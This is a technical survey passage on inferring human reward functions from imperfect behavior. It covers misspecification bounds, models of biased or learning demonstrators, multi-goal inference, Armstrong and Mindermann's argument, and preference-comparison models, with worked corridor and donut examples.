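The first theorem covers actions that vary continuously, such as how far to turn a dial. For any set of recorded actions and any model of human behavior, there is a hypothetical person whose behavior is arbitrarily close to the model in every state, yet who leads the learner to infer a reward whose squared error is more than half the largest possible.

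The proof constructs this person to fit the recorded actions. In the paper's example, someone sets a dial between 0 and 1, and an unknown reward parameter, also between 0 and 1, determines whether low or high settings are better. The learner sees one setting, at the very top, and infers a parameter near 1, but the true parameter is near 0. The person is also oddly drawn to an extremely narrow band around that setting and finds settings inside it a billion times as attractive as they should. The band is so narrow that the person's overall behavior hardly differs from what the learner's model predicts.

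Hong and colleagues regard such a person as contrived, and their second theorem rules the construction out. It requires strong log-concavity: as the reward parameter changes, the logarithm of each action's probability must follow a curve that bends downward everywhere, by at least some amount $\kappa$. An action that has lost favor as the parameter rises then cannot regain it. If the condition holds for both the person and the model, the expected error obeys

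$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \tilde\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{\kappa}\; \mathbb{E}_{s}\bigl[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \tilde\pi)\bigr]$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the inferred parameter and $\theta^*$ the true one. Halving the divergence halves the limit on the squared error. The average on the right weights each state by how often the person is in it, so a long pause counts heavily. In the corridor walk with an eight-second stop, nine of the eighteen recorded actions take place at position 5, and that one position gets half the weight.

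In the 5% and 30% example, how close the limit is to the actual error depends on the range of values the learner considers. Let the unknown parameter be $\beta c$. The walker's true value is $\beta c = 2.94$, which corresponds to waiting 5% of the time, and interruptions account for the rest of the waiting. With plenty of data, the learner infers $\ln(70/30) = 0.85$, a squared error of 4.4. If the learner considers values from 0 to 2.94, $\kappa$ is 0.0475 for its model and the limit is 13.6, about three times the actual error. If it considers values up to 5, $\kappa$ falls to 0.0066 and the limit rises to about 97, although the error is unchanged.

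Simple tasks can violate log-concavity. Hong and colleagues give a three-by-three grid example in which going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. They also derive upper bounds on the divergence when a person misjudges how the world works or discounts at a different rate from the model. The bounds grow in proportion to the mistake, but they can be too loose to be useful. With two actions, rewards of at most one point, and discount factors of 0.99 and 0.98, the bound is 200 nats, roughly 600 times the 0.32 in the example.

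Experiments produced much smaller errors than such limits would suggest. In three small grid tasks, the researchers simulated people who underestimated the chance of slipping or cared too little about the future. They also simulated people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad, and the learner had to infer where the pad was. In each case, small divergences led to small errors in the inferred reward.

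In a test with human data, ten people played Lunar Lander, and the researchers trained a single policy to imitate all their flights. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then gave the learner a series of models that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation policy in different proportions. The error in the inferred location shrank as the models came closer to the imitation policy, with no sudden failures.

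This is reasonable evidence that an ordinary, consistent human error need not be catastrophic, but weaker evidence that research on human behavior will steadily improve inference. The researchers improved the model by mixing in the correct answer, whereas a real attempt to correct one flaw could introduce another. The reward also had only one unknown number, the location of the pad, which left few ways for the inference to be wrong.

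### What each assumption tolerates

Given an assumption about human behavior, Skalse and Abate work out every departure from it that still lets the learner infer an acceptable reward function. Under the weaker of their two standards, the inferred reward function must have the same best policies as the true one. Under the stricter standard, it must rank all policies in the same order, including those that are not optimal.

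| Assumption | Departures that preserve the best policies | Departures that preserve the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Strict optimality | None | None |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often | A wrong $\beta$ only |
| Maximal causal entropy | Some, with no simple description | A wrong weight on randomness only |

Boltzmann rationality is clearly the safest of the three. Under the weaker standard, choice probabilities can follow an exponential curve, a straight line or no regular pattern, as long as the best action is the most common one in each state.

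None of the three is robust to a wrong discount factor. Suppose someone in a lobby can go straight to an office or stop at a counter on the way. A second version of the person's reward function adds 990 points for going to the counter and subtracts 1,000 points for the step from the counter to the office. With a discount factor of 0.99, the two changes add up to $990 - 0.99 \times 1000 = 0$, so both versions produce the same behavior. With a discount factor of 0.98, they add up to $990 - 980 = 10$ points, which may be enough to justify the detour.

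A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 therefore cannot tell the two versions apart, although the best behavior for a person who discounts at 0.98 differs between them. Bringing the two discount factors closer together does not solve the problem, because adding and subtracting millions of points instead of hundreds makes the best behavior differ again.

A mistake about how actions work causes the same problem. In an example from a later paper by Skalse and Abate, the floor of a grid may be slippery, in which case a step to the right lands straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down, each with probability one third. One reward function could give one point for each of these landings. Another could subtract a point for landing straight right and give two points for either diagonal. On the slippery floor, both give an average of one point for a step to the right. On a dry floor,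 the first gives a point for that step and the second subtracts one. A learner that is wrong about the floor cannot choose between the two functions.

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) show that a nearly correct discount factor does not guarantee a nearly correct reward function. In their first paper, they had supposed that it would probably lead to one. They measure error with a distance called STARC. To compute it, they remove differences that cannot affect the ranking of policies, scale both reward functions to the same size, and halve the distance between them. A value of 0 means that both rank all policies alike, 1 means that they rank them in opposite order, and unrelated reward functions are about 0.5 apart. A small STARC distance limits how much a person could lose, relative to the best and worst possible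 outcomes, if a machine optimized the inferred reward.

If the learner makes any error, however small, about the discount factor or the effects of actions, it cannot guarantee that the reward function it infers is less than 0.5 away from the true one. This is because the behavior fits reward functions that are almost as far apart as the scale allows, and whichever one the learner picks is at least half that distance from one of the others.

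A further theorem concerns small changes in the behavior itself. A walker who minds waiting very slightly ($\beta c = 0.01$) moves forward 50.25% of the time, and one who likes it just as slightly moves forward 49.75% of the time. A tiny disturbance in behavior is enough to mistake one for the other, yet the best policy for the first is to go to the door and for the second to stay in the corridor forever. Excluding weak preferences does not solve the problem in general, because a reward function can contain large numbers that cancel out and leave only a slight preference between actions.

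Even when the assumption is correct, the inferred reward may not be useful elsewhere. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) proves that reward functions which fit a person's behavior equally well can be as far apart as possible in a world with different dynamics or a different discount factor. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a more favorable conclusion for the narrower case where some reward function close to the true one fully explains the behavior. The learned reward then carries over to new settings about as well as the demonstrator's own, apart from the usual estimation error. This condition covers a wrong $\beta$, but a long phone call does not fit it easily, because the reward function that explains the call makes position 5 attractive.

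### Why one group is hopeful and the other is not

The results of Hong and colleagues are compatible with those of Skalse and Abate because the two papers measure different errors. For the walker who waits 30% of the time, the squared error in $\beta c$ is a seemingly large 4.4, but the STARC distance is zero if $\beta c$ is the only unknown, because 0.85 and 2.94 both mean that less waiting is better. For the two nearly indifferent walkers, the squared distance is 0.0004 and the STARC distance is 1. Skalse and Abate criticize squared distance for this reason. Hong and colleagues chose squared distance because they did not want to assume where a machine would later use the reward, and some environments can magnify any small disagreement.

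Hong and colleagues prove a bound on the average error over data sets that one person might produce, while Skalse and Abate require every reward function under consideration to pass. One pair of indistinguishable but very different candidates is therefore enough to fail Skalse and Abate's requirement. They note that a probabilistic version is possible if one considers only likely reward functions.

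A third difference, probably the most important in practice, is which reward functions count as candidates. Hong and colleagues assume that only one fits the data best, and their tests have a single unknown number, which rules out a reward function that gives 990 points at a counter and takes back 1,000 at the next step. Skalse and Abate acknowledge that excluding such candidates might avoid their negative results, but whoever excludes them must be sure not to exclude the true reward function. Large neural networks can represent many odd reward functions, so the pessimistic results deserve more weight there than in a model with two or three meaningful features.

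### Pauses that have nothing to do with reward

For interruptions, the most useful of these results concerns Boltzmann rationality and the best action. It can apply even when pauses have nothing to do with reward. The walker who waits 30% of the time still moves most of the time, so the learner correctly infers that moving is best. If outside interruptions take up 26% of all seconds, the learner gets this right for any walker whose $\beta c$ is above about 0.75. A walker in less of a hurry would wait more often than move, and the guarantee would fail. It also fails at position 5 in the single recorded walk, where the walker stays put for eight of the nine seconds.

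The error can change the full ranking of plans. If the interruptions happen only at position 5, a program that gives each position its own reward infers a penalty of 0.85 for waiting there and 2.94 for waiting elsewhere (with $\beta$ absorbed into the units). It would then rank a plan that stops at position 5 above one that stops at position 3, though the walker dislikes both stops equally. If interruptions are spread along the whole corridor, the program would estimate a faster route's value to the walker at less than a third of the true amount.

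The theorem behind the 2/κ bound does not strictly apply to such a walker. Interruptions continue no matter how much the walker dislikes waiting, so as $\beta c$ rises, the logarithm of the probability of waiting levels off instead of continuing to bend downward. In the one-number corridor the bound still holds, because with plenty of data a shorter argument requires only that the model's curve bend, which it does. But the bound only limits the size of the error and doesn't guarantee that the learner ranks plans correctly.

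All of these theorems assume that a person's policy is fixed, and *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* notes that several attempts to model uncertain or suboptimal people do too. Data from more walks will eventually outweigh a single phone call, but if the phone rings at the same rate every day, more data only makes the learner more certain of the wrong cost.

Watching people pursue rewards that are already known can show how much a pause means. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes training a program on such examples to map behavior directly to rewards, without a formula for how people choose. The program could learn that long pauses are weak evidence of what people want, provided the interruptions in its training examples resemble those it encounters later.

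### Waiting in recorded human behavior

Changing the assumption about how people plan may not change the inferred rewards much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) fitted two models to the behavior of 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. The standard model assumes that people plan over the whole future, and the other assumes that they look only a limited distance ahead. The rewards from the two models had a correlation of about 0.75 for the pedestrians and 0.86 for the drivers. Repeated training runs of the same model agreed only slightly better for the pedestrians, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.85, and about as well for the drivers, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.88.

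Agreement between two models does not show that either is right, especially since both use an exponential choice rule. The mismatch was also substantial in the simulated behavior. Pedestrians simulated with the standard model took no action less often than the real participants, by 15.5 percentage points. With the limited-foresight model, the shortfall was 4.9 points.

Yet neither model produced rewards that favored waiting. Kim and colleagues divided the crossing task into ten situations, according to the part of the road and how close the cars were. Participants waited more often than they stepped forward in six of them, but the inferred rewards favored stepping forward in all ten. A likely reason is that the recordings included the cars, so a model that plans ahead could explain a wait as a way to avoid a collision. The corridor log contains nothing that could explain the stop in this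 way.

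## Models of people who know too little, plan too briefly or pursue several goals

An observer can include possible causes of a pause in the model and infer them together with the reward. The plain Boltzmann model made the corridor walk with an eight-second stop about 2,400 times as probable for an unhurried walker ($\beta c = 0.22$) as for a hurried one ($\beta c = 2.30$). The observer can add phone calls to that model. A call starts in any given second with probability 1/1,000, has a one-in-eight chance of ending each second, and keeps the walker still until it ends. The same walk is now about five times as probable for the hurried walker as for the unhurried one, because one rare call is more probable than eight separate decisions to wait when a hurried walker has only a one-in-eleven chance of making each.

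The result depends on how common calls are. If they started less often than about once every hour and a half, the unhurried walker would again be the better explanation. One walk gives almost no evidence about the rate of calls, so the observer has to get it from another source.

### Ignorance, temptation and missing records

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, modeled false belief and temptation together. Their examples are short walks through a neighborhood with a vegetarian café, a noodle shop and two branches of a donut chain. One walker heads for the café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. Another reaches the café by a longer route that avoids this shop.

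For temptation they use hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward $d$ steps away by $1 + \delta d$, where $\delta$ sets how impatient the person is. Unlike ordinary discounting, it can reverse a preference as the options get closer. Suppose $\delta = 1$, donuts are worth 10 and the café is worth 18. The café looks better from a starting point six steps from the donuts and nine from the café (1.80 against 1.43), but the donuts look better once the person reaches the point where the routes part, two steps from the donuts and five from the café (3.33 against 3.00).

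The choice rule is the Boltzmann formula with this discounting built in:

$$P(a \mid s, d) \propto e^{\beta\, EU_d(s,a)}, \qquad EU_d(s,a) = \frac{R(s,a)}{1+\delta d} + \mathbb{E}\bigl[EU_{d+1}(s',a')\bigr]$$

People always choose their current action with $d = 0$, because it involves no delay. They differ in how they predict their own next action $a'$. A "naive" person expects to weigh things later as they do today, and so predicts $a'$ with delay $d+1$. A "sophisticated" person predicts $a'$ with delay 0, and so foresees the temptation and may avoid it. If the person is unsure about the world, such as whether the noodle shop is open, the formula also averages over their beliefs.

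The observer then treats everything about the person as unknown. If $\theta$ stands for the person's beliefs, rewards, type (naive, sophisticated or not impatient at all), $\delta$ and $\beta$, then

$$P(\theta \mid a_0, \dots, a_T) \propto P(\theta) \prod_{t=0}^{T} P(a_t \mid s_t, \theta)$$

In the example with $\delta = 1$ and donuts worth 10, a naive walker without noise sets out for the café only if the café is worth more than 14.3, and gives in to the donuts only if it is worth less than 20. So the program can infer from a walk that ended at the donut shop that the walker prefers the café. If the walker took the longer route to the café, they could have been avoiding temptation. If the noodle shop on that route was closed, they could also have wanted noodles and not known it was closed.

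Evans and colleagues compared these inferences with people's judgments. They asked 71 people to explain one of the two walks in their own words, without telling them what the walker knew or liked. The three most common explanations were a false belief, a plain preference and temptation, the same three that the model rated highest. In another test, 50 people saw a walker choose donuts twice and the café once. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that the walker preferred the café, and 54% of the people agreed. With a reported margin of 7 points, that result is consistent with an even split, so it is weak evidence that people look past the more frequent choice. The walkers were also fictional, so there were no known preferences to check the answers against, and the researchers call for a better standard than human opinion.

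Steinhardt and Evans apply the same discounting to a delay of days. In their example, Alice has nine days to finish a tedious paper and starts on the last day. After six days, a program that allows only for random noise gives a very high probability that she values finishing the paper less than avoiding the work. When she does finish, its estimate jumps back to about where it began, because it now attributes the whole sequence to noise. A program that allows for hyperbolic discounting never gives a high probability that she doesn't care about finishing.

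In those examples the person may know less than the observer, but the reverse is common in medical data. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine doctors who give treatment A to the quarter of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the data set omits blood pressure, ordinary IRL infers that B is better and that doctors make a mistake a quarter of the time.

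Their method measures how much information would have to be missing for the decisions to be nearly optimal. It fits one reward function $\bar r$ to all the recorded cases, freezes it, and then looks for the smallest corrections $z_n$ to the rewards in each case $n$ that make the actions look right:

$$r(z_n, x, a) = \bar r(x,a) + \sum_j e^{-\lVert x - \mu_j \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2}\, z_{n,j,a}$$

Each correction acts only near a point $\mu_j$ in the space of recorded observations $x$, and its size is the sum of the absolute values of $z_n$. In simulated navigation, where a hidden signal directed the traveler left or right, the average size was 1.2 with one hidden signal and 2.7 with two independent ones. On records of intensive-care patients with low blood pressure, the average was 13.7 when the program received only the time and 5.6 when it received all the recorded variables. Giving it the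 time and only variables with little predictive power barely lowered the average, to 13.6.

The correction is therefore larger when more relevant information is withheld. With all variables, the match to the doctors' actions improves from 63% to 89%, but this is weaker evidence because the program fits each correction to the same actions it then explains. The method also assumes that the doctors were right. In the corridor example, it would correctly count a phone call as missing information, but it would count a lapse of attention the same way. Because it fits the shared reward to all the walks before adding corrections, a long stop can also distort that reward.

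### Unfamiliar controls

People who operate a machine can be wrong about what their actions do. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, assume that such a person acts nearly optimally for the world as they imagine it. The program first watches the person do tasks whose rewards $R_i$ it already knows, and looks for imagined dynamics $\hat T$ that would explain the actions:

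$$Q_i(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \hat T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\bigl[R_i(s,a,s') + \gamma V_i(s')\bigr], \qquad V_i(s) = \ln \sum_a e^{Q_i(s,a)}$$

The action values $Q_i$ differ between tasks, but $\hat T$ must be the same in all of them. With only one task, any behavior could be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the goal, but that belief cannot explain movements toward several different goals. After estimating $\hat T$, the program uses it in place of the real dynamics to infer unknown rewards.

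In a simulated grid world, standard IRL failed to learn the rewards of a person with badly wrong beliefs about the controls, but the two-stage method recovered those rewards accurately. A method that estimated beliefs and rewards together did better than chance but much worse than the two-stage method.

Reddy and colleagues then asked 12 people to play the spacecraft game Lunar Lander. The estimated beliefs described a slower game than the real one, which is consistent with players crashing because they underestimated gravity. When the program replaced each command with the action that would have the effect the player seemed to expect, players landed more often and crashed less. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that their intended actions were carried out rose from 2.75 to 5.25. But the assistance also slowed the craft by 30%, which might make landing easier even if the estimated beliefs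 were wrong. The experiment took the players' rewards as known, so the evidence for better reward inference comes only from the simulation.

This approach assumes that the person's beliefs stay the same. Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, simulated people who were still learning. Each one starts with an estimate of zero for every action value, acts by the Boltzmann rule on the current estimates, and updates them after each attempt:

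$$\hat Q(s,a) \leftarrow \frac{N}{N+1}\,\hat Q(s,a) + \frac{1}{N+1}\,y$$

Here $N$ counts the earlier visits to that state and action, and $y$ is what the latest attempt suggests the action is worth.

A learner's changes of mind can help reveal what they value. Suppose a machine has two buttons, one that usually gives an apple and another that usually gives a banana. As the machine becomes less reliable, an experienced person has less reason to prefer either button, and when both fruits are equally likely from each button, their choices reveal nothing about which fruit they prefer. A beginner who gets an apple and presses the same button again still shows that they like apples. In a small grid world, learners revealed more about their rewards than people with a fixed policy when both acted rather randomly ($\beta = 2$), but less when both acted precisely ($\beta = 10$).

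A program that wrongly modeled a learner as having a fixed policy learned almost nothing about what the person valued. It started by assigning a 4% probability to the true reward function among 25 candidates, and after 181 attempts that probability had barely changed. It did worst on the earliest attempts, which supports the common practice of letting people rehearse before recording them. A program that modeled the person as learning, but by the wrong rule, usually did much better. For one type of learner, most of the wrong rules still led to a probability of at least 20%. Similarly, Chan and colleagues found that knowing the kind of flaw was often sufficient when the flaw was fixed. Both results come only from simulations.

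*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* examines what an observer can infer without knowing how the person learns. It first assumes only that the person's average shortfall, compared with always taking the best action, shrinks toward zero. An observer who always guesses that the person's latest action is the best one will then do almost as well as the person. But no method can guarantee an accurate estimate of the rewards themselves, however long the observer watches, because a person who stops making mistakes no longer shows how much worse the alternatives are. If the person's choices instead settle into a Boltzmann pattern with a known $\beta$, averaging past choices recovers the rewards up to a constant.

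### Planning a few steps at a time

A person may know the world perfectly and still be unable to plan far enough ahead. Tan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model someone who thinks for a while, acts on the best partial plan found, and thinks again when the plan runs out or something unexpected happens. A random number sets the search budget, meaning how many possible situations the person examines before acting. Very short and very long searches are both unlikely. During the search, the person examines situation $s$ with probability

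$$P(s) \propto e^{-f(s,g)/\tau}, \qquad f(s,g) = c(s) + h(s,g)$$

where $c$ is the cost of getting to $s$, $h$ is a rough guess at the remaining distance to goal $g$, and $\tau$ controls how haphazard the search is. Randomness therefore enters when the person plans, and the person then carries out the plan faithfully. The observer keeps a set of hypotheses, each a goal with a partial plan, drops those that stop matching the person's movements, and extends the rest as needed.

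One test domain is a maze in which each key opens one door and the aim is to get one of three gems. In one example, a player who wants the blue gem picks up a key, realizes that a second door needs another key, and goes back for it. In another, the player uses the only key in hand to get closer to the gem and can then never reach it. The model accounts for both errors, because a short search can end at a promising spot that turns out to be a dead end. In the first example, a Boltzmann model wrongly continues to favor the yellow gem after the player has turned back, because it assigns a substantial probability to undoing a previous step as random noise.

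Tan and colleagues asked eight people to judge the goals behind ten recordings, six of which showed inefficient or failed plans. The model's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human judgment, compared with 0.51 for the Boltzmann model. This is good evidence that the model resembles how people infer each other's goals, though the group was very small.

Its advantage in accuracy is narrower. The researchers compared it with a Boltzmann model that had access to the full recordings in advance, which no real observer would have. After a quarter of each recording, the search-budget model ranked the true goal first more often than the Boltzmann model in three of four domains. After three quarters, the Boltzmann model was ahead in all four, by 80% to 74% in the maze and by 100% to 87% in a computer-security task. Modeling the planning seems to help most when the observer has to act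 early. The search-budget model also does not account for how long a person thinks before moving, although a larger search should take longer.

### Two goals in one recording

People who do two tasks side by side may be efficient at both. Suppose someone carries papers between a desk at position 0 and a printer at position 4, and a log records one round trip: 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0. The program assumes a single goal at some position $g$, with a reward that falls with the square of the distance from $g$. The log odds of stepping right rather than left at position $x$ are then $2(g - x)$ for a suitable $\beta$. At positions 0 and 4, only one direction is possible.

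The person left positions 1, 2 and 3 once in each direction. Taking the printer as the goal makes the return trip a series of very unlikely mistakes, and taking the desk as the goal makes the outward trip one. The best fit is $g = 2$, which makes the log about 600 times as probable as either true goal does. A machine that acted on this result would go to the middle of the corridor and stay there, where the person never stopped. A program that could give each position its own reward would instead wrongly conclude that the person doesn't care which way to go.

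The log is about 270 times as probable under a program that allows two goals and one switch at the printer as it is under the midpoint. If the program also models when switches happen, with a one-in-ten chance at each step, the log is still about 17 times as probable as under the midpoint.

Methods of this kind are called multi-intention IRL. Some only sort whole recordings by goal, which would not help with the round trip. *Deep Adaptive Multi-Intention Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bighashdel, Meletis and colleagues, 2021) estimates the number of reward functions from unlabeled demonstrations rather than requiring it in advance. Later methods allow a person to change goals partway through a recording. *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model* (Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker, 2026) describes three of them. Dynamic IRL (2022) mixes several maps of rewarding places in proportions that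 change smoothly over time. Hierarchical inverse Q-learning (2024) has sudden switches, but their probability depends only on the current goal. In SWIRL (2025), that probability also depends on the current state and a short stretch of history.

Switches often depend on a longer history, as when someone gives up after failing repeatedly. Sheng and colleagues therefore use a small recurrent neural network, which carries a running summary of the recording so far. At step $i$ it gives goal $k$ a weight $f_{i,k}$, and the program combines this with how well the goal explains the action:

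$$w_{i,k} = \frac{f_{i,k}\,\pi_k(a_i \mid s_i)}{\sum_j f_{i,j}\,\pi_j(a_i \mid s_i)}$$

In the round trip, suppose the network gives both goals a weight of one half when the person steps left from position 3. That step has probability 0.998 if the goal is the desk and 0.119 if it is the printer, so the desk's weight for that step rises to 89%. The program then fits a separate reward function to each goal, counting every step in proportion to its weight for that goal, and repeats the two stages until the result settles.

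The method divided recordings of people remotely operating a robot arm into four recognizable phases: approaching or leaving an object, grasping, carrying, and idling with minor adjustments. Separating out the idling keeps it from distorting the other three reward functions, but it also produces a reward function for idling, as though the operator wanted to idle. Someone still has to decide which of the four phases are goals.

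The data did not determine the number of goals either, because predictions of new recordings kept improving as the number rose from two to six. The researchers present the version with four goals because adding more produced phases too brief to interpret, such as passing adjustments of the gripper. The method also assigns each step to a single goal, so it can represent someone who alternates between two tasks but not someone who talks on the phone while walking.

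### One policy, several readings

Each of these models explains more behavior by adding possible causes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer who included all of these causes in one model still could not tell from behavior which were at work, even knowing exactly what the person would do in every situation.

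One model divides a person into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which turns rewards into a policy and contains all the person's skill, bias and bad habits. Behavior shows only the resulting policy, $\pi = p(R)$. Any reward function fits the observed policy when paired with a planner that produces that policy whatever the rewards are. Suppose the walker's complete policy is to walk to the door, stopping for eight seconds at position 5. At least three pairs of planner and reward function fit this policy perfectly.

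| Reading | Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|---|
| Zero reward | Follows this routine whatever the rewards are | Zero for everything |
| Rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the walker takes, 0 for any other |
| Anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each action the walker takes, 0 for any other |

Under the first reading, a machine built to help the walker would have no reason to act. Under the second, it would make sure the walker stopped for the full eight seconds, and under the third, it would try to prevent every step the walker takes. More observations cannot show which reading is right, because all three predict the same behavior. Without further assumptions, whatever the machine does will, under some reward function, fall short of the best outcome by at least half the largest possible shortfall.

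A preference for simpler explanations gives little reason to reject these three readings, absurd as they seem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a pair of planner and reward function. For any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. Building one of the three strange pairs from the policy then takes only a few more lines of code, so the programs for all three are nearly as short as the program for the simplest pair that fits.

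A sensible description of a person would probably be longer. It would have to specify how strong each bias is and when it applies, and people disagree about such things. This part of the argument is qualitative, and the paper presents it as a conjecture. Another part doesn't need it. If $(p, R)$ is the correct description, then a planner that does the opposite of $p$, combined with the reward function $-R$, produces the same behavior and is only slightly longer. Simplicity therefore cannot tell what a person wants from its exact opposite. (The result does depend on the programming language, since one could invent a language in which the correct pair happens to be very short.)

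### What else could separate them

The argument rules out inferring values from behavior with no assumption except simplicity, but every practical method assumes more. People constantly judge what others want and where they go wrong, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions not learned from observing behavior alone, which they call normative assumptions. The discounting formula of Evans and colleagues is an example, because it treats a last-minute donut as a lapse rather than a preference. A taste for walking toward cafés and eating donuts could also explain the same walk. How widely people share such assumptions is an open question. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that judgments about rationality differ between cultures, and that people judge their own values differently when the order of the questions changes.

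Another reply uses several tasks and assumes that the person has the same biases in all of them. This is not enough by itself, because the behavior in every task would still fit if all the reward functions were negated and the planner were reversed to seek low reward. The approach becomes much stronger if the observer knows the rewards in some tasks, as in the work of Reddy and colleagues. Suppose a walker goes to the door when asked to fetch something from behind it, and to the window when asked to close it. The change in behavior rules out a planner that ignores rewards, and walking toward the target rules out one that always seeks low reward. A planner that sought high reward in these two tasks and low reward in all others would still fit, but it would take longer to describe, so a preference for simpler explanations helps here. The observer still has to assume that the walker wanted to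 comply.

*Inferring reward functions from demonstrators with unknown biases*, a 2019 conference submission, does not assume a particular bias. Armstrong and Mindermann, in a revised version of their own paper, write that the program starts with a flexible planner that is close to Boltzmann-rational and adapts it to a systematically irrational person. They call the approach a promising first try. Starting close to rationality is itself an assumption, and it keeps the program from concluding that the person is anti-rational.

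*Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) studies yes-or-no choices made under uncertainty, where the preference is a trade-off between two kinds of mistake. For example, a doctor who starts treatment as soon as the chance of illness passes 20% must consider a missed illness four times as bad as an unnecessary treatment. The paper proves that an observer can identify such trade-offs exactly even when the person decides suboptimally, and that this is easier when the decision problem is more uncertain. The result addresses ordinary human error but doesn't fully answer Armstrong and Mindermann, since someone who had the opposite preferences and always chose the worse option would make the same decisions.

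### Why better predictions may not help

Researchers usually choose between models by how well they predict behavior. Steinhardt and Evans give an example in which this favors the wrong model. Someone does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on the hundredth. A model that assumes the person enjoys boring tasks is right 99% of the time. A model that accounts for the goal could be right every time, but a few small errors about the plan would bring it below 99%. Researchers would then choose the first model, which would predict that the person continues with the boring task even after a shortcut appears.

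Richer data might favor the correct model, because someone working toward a goal does the boring task differently from someone who enjoys it. Steinhardt and Evans consider this objection reasonable but cite a discouraging precedent from language modeling. Linguists describe sentences as trees, but models with built-in tree structure predicted the next word less well than simpler models that treated text as a sequence.

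A simulation by Sheng and colleagues gives a modest example of the same gap. The simulated person heads for a goal, but each barrier adds 15 percentage points to the chance of giving up and going back, up to 90%. Their switching model predicted new behavior better than the other methods did. Yet a method with a single reward function was slightly more accurate on the values for the main goal (an error of 2.06 against 2.40), though less accurate on the values for giving up (6.74 against 5.60). The difference on the main goal is within the variation between test runs, so it shows only that better prediction brought no clear gain there.

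Even perfect prediction would not always settle what a person values. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a smoker who would keep smoking even if a treatment that always worked were available, perhaps because he is in denial about the risks. The theory that Bob values smoking correctly predicts his behavior in a wide range of imagined situations. Steinhardt and Evans still think that a machine assisting him should not offer him cigarettes at random moments, and that people know this from experience with addiction rather than from a formula.

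Steinhardt and Evans see more promise in predicting the choices people make after thinking at length, consulting experts or trying out the options. Such choices may be a better guide to what people value, but the two researchers say the idea is still hard to turn into practical algorithms that learn safely.

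## Preference comparisons between stretches of behavior

People can often recognize good behavior that they could not produce themselves. An operator who hesitates before every grasp can still tell a clean grasp from a clumsy one on video. In a preference comparison, a judge uses this ability to pick the better of two short clips. The clips can come from a machine, so the data need not contain the judge's own pauses and wrong turns. Near-copies of a path also cause fewer problems, because the judge compares only two clips, while the maximum-entropy formula compares a demonstrated path with every other path the program includes.

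The program still has to assume some link between what judges want and what they answer. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{e^{\beta S(\sigma_1)}}{e^{\beta S(\sigma_1)} + e^{\beta S(\sigma_2)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,[S(\sigma_1) - S(\sigma_2)]}}$$

The left side is the probability that the judge prefers clip $\sigma_1$ to clip $\sigma_2$, $S$ is the score of a clip, and $\beta$ again measures how reliably the judge picks the better option. This is the Boltzmann rule with two options. If $\beta = 1$, a clip that scores one point higher than the other has a 73% chance of being preferred, and a clip that scores three points higher has a 95% chance. The program looks for the reward function that makes the recorded answers most probable.

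The formula does not define the score, and the definition decides what a pause inside a clip means.

### Summed reward or regret

Most methods assume that judges add up the reward within each clip, a sum that researchers call the partial return. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people instead notice how far a clip departs from the best possible behavior. They measure this by regret, the sum of what each action loses compared with the best one:

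$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \bigl[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\bigr] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$$

The score of a clip is then its regret with a minus sign. If every action has a certain outcome, the values of the states in the middle cancel, which leaves

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Bigl[\sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\Bigr]$$

Regret therefore includes whatever remains to be done when the clip ends. In the corridor, for example, the walker loses one point for each second before reaching the door. Two five-second clips both start at position 4, from which the best possible walker would score −6.

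| Clip | Summed reward | Value of the final position | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks throughout, from position 4 to 9 | −5 | −1 | 0 |
| Steps to position 5, waits three seconds, steps to 6 | −5 | −4 | 3 |

The summed rewards are equal, so a model based on them predicts that judges will split 50–50. Regret differs by three points, so a regret model with $\beta = 1$ predicts that 95% will prefer the clip without the pause.

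A clip can also end just before something important happens. In an example from Knox and colleagues, one clip shows a car speeding toward a brick wall but stops before the crash, while another shows a car escaping the wall with a scrape. The first clip ranks higher by summed reward, because only the scrape has been penalized so far, but the second ranks higher by regret.

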